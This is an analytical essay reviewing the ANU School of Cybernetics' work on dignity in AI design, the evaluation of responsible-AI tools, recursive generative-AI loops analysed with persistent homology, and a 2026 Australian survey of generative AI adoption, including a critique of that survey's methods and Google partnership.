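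The comparison works only if researchers measure dignity, as sociologists measure status. Lamberton and colleagues accept this. They ask authors to say which kind of dignity they mean, and they distinguish a designer's intention to show respect from a user's feeling of being respected. They cite survey measures of that feeling, including one with only five questions. The published accounts of the Lens mostly cover the designers' intentions. A charity whose grant CLASSIEfier put in the wrong category might not feel respected, and a five-question survey would be an easy way to find out.

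### Usability and effectiveness

A responsible AI tool is a checklist, template, software package or process meant to help developers find and reduce ethical problems in an AI system. The Lens is one, and so is a standard form for describing voice data. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviews how the makers of such tools test them. Like Glen Berman's notebook study, the review isn't one of the School of Cybernetics' outputs. Nitesh Goyal and Michael Madaio were at Google Research, and Google's researchers have produced tools of this kind. The three say they have developed such tools themselves, which gives them a stake in the subject, although their findings are unflattering to toolmakers.

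They distinguish usability from effectiveness. A tool is usable if its intended users can easily put it into practice. It is effective to the extent that using it causes the intended result in a given setting. Their example is a form for documenting datasets. The form is usable if developers find it clear and can fill it in within an hour. If its purpose is to reduce the misuse of data, it is effective only if a company that adopts it misuses data less often as a result. A usable form could still be ineffective, for instance because nobody reads the completed copies.

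Berman and colleagues analysed 37 publications on evaluations of 27 tools. Most evaluations were about usability, which researchers mainly examined through small qualitative studies in laboratory settings. Most did not examine whether the tool achieved its overall aim. This may partly be due to what Olsen, a user interface researcher, called the "usability trap", in which researchers feel they must run a usability experiment, even a flawed one, to get published. The review covers only published evaluations. Companies may have better unpublished evidence, but outsiders cannot use it to choose a tool.

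Berman and colleagues want researchers to start from the claim they hope to make and choose a test that could support it. They call for a framework for responsible AI tools similar to the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up to judge studies of new curricula and other changes in teaching by common standards. They want the research community to share the work, because the people who build these tools rarely have much money or time.

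AI developers, however, have no agreed equivalent of school exam results. Berman and colleagues concede that measures may not exist for many of the goals and that people disagree about what fairness means. They also warn that too narrow a focus on evaluation could suppress new ideas. Two years later, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reported that AI development also lacks structured incident reviews like those in safety-critical industries. Without records from such reviews, it is hard to tell whether a tool has made failures rarer.

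*Right the Docs* doesn't pass the review's test, but it would be unfair to expect it to, since Reid and Williams were describing a problem and had not yet built the form they recommend. They cite some evidence for the first step, an experiment by Karen Boyd in which documentation helped machine-learning engineers notice ethical problems in training data. Engineers must still fix the problems they notice, so a fuller test would give some teams a standard form and others the usual mixture of papers and files, ask them all to build a recogniser, and compare the error rates for each accent. This trial is feasible because researchers can count wrong words far more easily than violations of dignity.

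Ruster's work comes closer in one respect. A real team has used the Lens in its daily work, which is better evidence than an afternoon's laboratory session, and the permission to delay releases is the kind of change in practice that Berman and colleagues want evaluators to look for. It is much less clear that the Lens caused the change. Oliva-Altamirano was already looking for an ethical framework when she found this one, and a team she led might have introduced reviews with almost any checklist. Most of the evidence also comes from people who designed the Lens or chose to use it. For now, it supports the claim that a motivated team can use the Lens and wants to keep it.

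A randomised trial with seven people would be pointless, but the team could write down its plans for a new product before applying the Lens, then record every change that followed and why. A second organisation, preferably one not led by an enthusiast, could do the same. If the Lens changed few decisions there, Ruster would learn that the Lens's effect depends on the sort of team that adopts it.

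### Training on AS ISO/IEC 42001

The school also offers training on AS ISO/IEC 42001, the Australian edition of the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its systems and their likely effects on people. The organisation must then audit its own work and correct any problems it finds, which makes the process a feedback loop. An outside auditor can certify that the process is in place. The standard sets no maximum error rate for a speech recogniser, so a certified company still has to decide how accurately its product should recognise New Zealanders' speech.

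## Generative AI: an experiment with linked models and a national survey

Ben Swift and Adrian Schmidt of the School of Cybernetics built PANIC! (Playground AI Network for Interactive Creativity), an installation first shown in 2022. It links generative AI models in a feedback loop, so that each model's output becomes the next one's input. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *PANIC!*, visitors choose the models and the starting prompt, press a large red button and then watch the pictures and captions move across the gallery wall.

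Visitors tend to wonder whether the loop is stuck, and whether a slightly different prompt would have led to the same place. Swift and Hong (2025) tried to answer such questions by measurement in *Semantic topologies in the recursive application of generative AI models*. Sungyeon Hong supplied the mathematics.

### From a prompt to a path

Suppose an image model is given the prompt "a red apple". It has to put the apple somewhere, perhaps on a wooden table. A captioning model then describes the picture as "an apple on a wooden table". The image model receives only this caption, so the table now matters about as much as the apple, and the next picture may show a whole kitchen. Because each caption leaves out most of the picture and each new picture adds things that weren't in the caption, the apple may well have gone after twenty steps.

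Swift and Hong ran loops of this kind with popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models included Flux Schnell, which makes images from text, and BLIP-2, which describes images.

The researchers compared the outputs using embedding models, which turn a text or an image into a long list of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Items with similar meanings are close together, so a caption about a dog is near one about a cat and far from one about gelato. Each run of the loop becomes a sequence of points, which form a tight cluster if the run keeps returning to one subject.

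### The shape of the path

Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points at every scale, so a researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand how close two points must be to count as neighbours. The researcher starts with a short distance, joins every pair of points within that distance, and fills in a triangle wherever lines connect three points to one another. As the distance grows, clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The method records the distance at which each change happens.

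Four points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. At any distance below 1, they are four separate pieces. At 1, the sides of the square connect them into a single piece with a hole in the middle. At √2, or about 1.41, the diagonals connect the remaining pairs of points, triangles cover the square and the hole disappears. The hole therefore lasts from 1 to 1.41, a lifetime of 0.41.

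Twelve evenly spaced points around a circle of radius 1 form a loop at about 0.52 and keep it until about 1.73, a lifetime of 1.21. Moving the points slightly changes these figures only slightly, so researchers tend to treat long-lived features as real structure and very short-lived ones as probable noise.

A single run can produce many features, and persistence entropy summarizes their lifetimes in one number. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the features, where *p* is each feature's share of the total lifetime. A low value means that a few features dominate. Two features that last equally long give 0.69, but if one lasts nine times as long as the other, the entropy is 0.33.

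The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Playing Telephone with AI* describes the early findings. Some outputs clustered tightly around repeated themes, which suggests that certain models tend towards particular themes. Replacing one model with another changed the pattern. In some cases the entropy values fell into two groups, from which the school infers that the system oscillates between an ordered state, where it stays near a few themes, and a more chaotic one, where it jumps between subjects.

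The two groups could have a simpler cause. If each value describes a whole run, some runs may have settled early while others never settled, without any run switching between the two states. Swift and Hong could check this by measuring successive stretches of the same run. Standard persistent homology also uses only the distances between points, not the order of the steps, so a loop among the points doesn't prove that the run went from apples to kitchens and back.

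The distances also come from an AI model and depend on how that model measures similarity. The ANU School of Cybernetics' software for the experiment, *PANIC-TDA*, can repeat an analysis with several embedding models, which would be a sensible check. It can also start several runs from one prompt, and its sample settings specify four runs of 100 steps from "a red apple". But neither the paper's abstract nor the school's article gives the number of runs behind the findings, and the abstract calls the analysis preliminary. The school's suggestion that each network of models may have its own "topological fingerprint" is best read as a hypothesis for a larger experiment.

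### Where other loops end up

Hintze and colleagues published a separate study of such loops in the journal *Patterns* in December 2025. One of their prompts described a prime minister trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reports that the pictures kept ending up in the same dozen styles across roughly 1,000 runs. According to Energy Daily, the researchers extended some loops to 1,000 cycles. The images usually settled after about 100, but could suddenly jump to a different motif hundreds of steps later. This is more direct evidence of switching than two groups of entropy values, because the researchers saw the switch happen within a run. Hintze suspects that the training data are responsible, since they contain so many photographs of sport, buildings and scenery.

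*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Conde, Cheung and Martínez, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a different result. It started from images and used OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, and the loop moved away from the first image without converging on anything specific. The difference may be due to the models or to how convergence is defined. Twelve broad styles can include many different pictures, and a loop that needs 100 steps to converge will not appear to be converging after ten.

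Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) treats the *Patterns* result as a warning about culture, because software increasingly turns images into text and text into images, and people often just choose from what it offers. But when a loop runs by itself, nobody rejects the dull pictures, as an art director often would. A better test would have a person choose one of four images every ten steps, to see whether the run still ended in a stock style. PANIC! would suit this test well because it already has visitors who could make the choices.

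The school also uses computer-free activities to teach how language models work. It exhibited a pen-and-paper language model at the launch of its Cybernetic Studio in October 2025, as Swift (2025) announced in *Cybernetic Studio Launch @ SXSW Sydney*. In the school's LLMs Unplugged lessons, pupils count which words follow which in a short text and use the counts to write new sentences. The school doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of what they learn.

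### Who uses generative AI

The school's evidence about the general public comes from *AI Adoption in Australia*, for which Herrington, Biddle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,577 adults through a commercial online panel between 8 and 19 October 2025. They weighted the answers by age, sex, education and employment, so if the panel had too few people who left school early, for example, the answers of those who did respond counted for more.

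In the survey, 48.6% of adults said they had used generative AI. Even after weighting, the survey may overstate the use of AI, especially among older people, because people who join an online panel are probably more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education.

| Group | Had ever used generative AI |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | more than 70% |
| 65 to 74 | 17.2% |
| 75 and over | 12.3% |
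| University degree | 66.7% |
| Year 12 or a non-degree qualification | 47.3% |
| Did not complete Year 12 | 24.5% |
| Lives in a capital city | 53.2% |
| Lives elsewhere | 39.5% |

Men were more interested than women in emerging technology (61.5% compared with 44.2%), but Herrington and colleagues found no association between gender and having used generative AI.

"Ever used" includes people who tried ChatGPT once in 2023. Among users, 51.8% (about a quarter of all adults) used generative AI at home at least one or two days a week. Only 8.6% of users, or about 4% of adults, used it at home every day. Use at work was a little more frequent, with 9.8% of employed users using it there daily. The most common purpose in both places was looking up facts.

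The researchers asked only about deliberate use, so someone who reads the AI summary above their search results every morning could truthfully answer no. Of all respondents, 54.8% said they were aware when they were using generative AI inside another product, but they probably couldn't account for the times they didn't notice.

The introduction to the survey report mentions a McKinsey figure of 72% for frequent use in 2025. McKinsey surveys people in business about their organisations, so its figure shouldn't be compared with one for all adults, many of whom are retired.

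The Australian figures are also more than a year old. At the time, 35.5% of non-users expected to start using generative AI within 12 months, though nearly all of them expected to use it only a little. If all of them started, and no one else did, about two thirds of adults would have tried it by October 2026. But people's plans are a poor guide to what they do, and repeating the survey would give a much better estimate.

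### Benefits and worries

Among users, 72.2% agreed that generative AI saves them time. When Herrington and colleagues asked what they did with the saved time, the most common answer was free personal time (63.2%), followed by more complex tasks (59.3%), more of the same task (58.1%) and more creative tasks (54.6%). Respondents could agree with more than one answer. The report's executive summary and the Australian National University's press release, *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), list the three kinds of extra work but leave out the free time. An employer who read only the summary would get too favourable an impression of how people use the time they save.

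Of employed users, 51.9% said that generative AI improves how well they do their job, and 59.9% of student users said it helps them as students. Among managers and professionals, 70.3% had used it, and 61.0% of those users thought it improved their work. Among other workers, 51.8% had used it, and 43.1% of those users thought it improved their work. Multiplying these rates shows that about 43% of all managers and professionals and 22% of all other workers have used generative AI and think it improves their work.

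These are people's opinions of their own work. Nobody checked their reports for errors or timed how long they took to write. Users had also chosen to try the technology, and those who found it useless had little reason to become regular users. In an interview accompanying the survey, one person described spending another hour or two correcting the AI's output. A respondent in that position could still agree that AI saves time, if writing the document without AI would have taken longer.

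When asked what limits their use of generative AI, 65.8% of respondents cited concerns about personal data, 57.0% a lack of training or skills, and 53.8% the fear that frequent use would weaken their critical thinking. These respondents included people who had never used generative AI. The fear about critical thinking was common at every age and level of education. It differed significantly only by gender, with women slightly more likely than men to report it.

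### Opinions on who should govern AI

Two thirds of respondents (66.2%) agreed that government is responsible for governing the use of generative AI. Smaller shares said the same of organisations that use it (61.0%), individual users (59.1%), and the companies that develop or provide it (about 49% each). An independent authority had the lowest share of the six options, at 48.1%, with a further 35.4% having no view either way. Respondents could agree with every option, so the results don't show which they would choose if they could pick only one.

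Respondents had firmer views about elections. Almost eight in ten were concerned about generative AI in politics, 60.8% would ban it from election campaigns, and 78.4% supported penalties for deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images or recordings. Only 22.1% thought the use of AI in campaigns was already well regulated.

General questions like these make it easy to agree that something ought to be done. Herrington and colleagues therefore added a vignette experiment, in which each respondent reads a short invented scenario whose details vary at random. Respondents had to imagine reading a document by a named person, part of which AI had generated. The researchers varied five details:

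- the name, from a list of 40 that signalled different genders and ethnic backgrounds
- the profession: journalist, academic researcher, government official, medical doctor or lawyer
- the person's age group, from the 20s to the 60s
- whether the respondent had known the person for many years or had never met them
- how much of the document came from AI: a small proportion, some, about half or most

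Each respondent read a randomly assigned version, so a difference between the answers to two versions should be due to the detail that changed. There were 120 possible versions, not counting differences in names, with about 30 respondents for each. That is too few to compare single versions, but the researchers could compare everyone who read about a doctor with everyone who read about a journalist.

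Averaged over all versions, 29.3% of respondents found the use of AI acceptable and 35.1% did not. These figures depend on the mix of scenarios, and would have been different if the researchers had written more scenarios about small proportions. Opinion on labelling was much clearer, with 77.3% wanting a label on the document. 41.5% thought the person wasn't doing their job properly.

People were more accepting when AI had written less of the document and when they supposedly knew its author. The author's gender, ethnic background and age made no significant difference. The author's profession did not affect whether people found the use acceptable, but respondents were less likely to think that a doctor or an official was neglecting the job than that a journalist was, and more likely to want the government to regulate how doctors and officials use AI.

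The report does not give the size of any of these effects, such as how many percentage points acceptance fell when AI had written most of the document instead of a small part. Herrington and colleagues call the association with familiarity "large" but give no figure, and refer readers to an appendix table that is missing from the published report. They also contradict themselves on labelling. In the results, people who read about a smaller AI contribution were more likely to want a label, but in the summary of the same experiment they were less likely to. The second version sounds more plausible, but only the missing table could settle it. A regulator would also need that table to decide how much AI text should trigger a label.

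### Google's part in the survey

The cover of the report by Herrington and colleagues describes it as a partnership between Google and ANU. All four authors work at ANU, three of them at the School of Cybernetics. Google sells generative AI, so readers should know who paid for the survey and who had the final say over its questions and conclusions. Neither the report nor the press release explains what Google contributed, and the university's repository record names no funder.

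Many of the results were probably unwelcome to Google. Only 43.3% of respondents trusted technology companies to develop or manage generative AI responsibly, compared with 68.4% for universities and research institutions, a result that favours the other partner. Respondents' worries about personal data and support for government control are equally awkward for a company in Google's position.

The policy recommendations deserve more suspicion than the percentages. One of them, to help government, industry and schools tailor existing AI models to Australian needs, draws on interviews with 15 senior people from nine organisations, including the consulting firm KPMG, federal departments, ANU itself and several private technology companies. The researchers recruited them through their own networks. Interviewees argued that Australia should adapt existing models rather than build new ones. They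 may be right, given what it costs to train a large model, but this advice would also benefit companies that sell existing models. The researchers report "strong agreement" on the point without saying how many of the 15 spoke about it.

They report some other interview results more precisely than 15 people can support. A chart attributes 27% of the reasons for adopting AI to productivity and 23% to strategy, but these are shares of the remarks that the researchers sorted into categories, so one talkative interviewee could shift them. The introduction also leads readers to expect a survey of organisations, but the report contains no results from one. The interviews are better read as examples of how managers think. One told the researchers that every click on "generate" uses water and electricity and also encourages companies to build more of these tools, which is the kind of feedback effect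 that cybernetics studies.

### International work on AI governance

Australia can't settle many of these questions alone, because most of the models come from companies abroad. The school has played a modest part in international discussions. It produced a French-Australian discussion paper for the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Angie Abdilla, who works on Indigenous knowledge and technology at the school, contributed to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published shortly before the summit. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm, and leaves the choice of policy to governments. It drew on about a hundred experts, so one person's influence is hard to trace. *AI Adoption in Australia* does include a recommendation in Abdilla's field. It recommends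 that the government build First Nations data sovereignty, the right of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples to govern data about themselves, into its AI policy.
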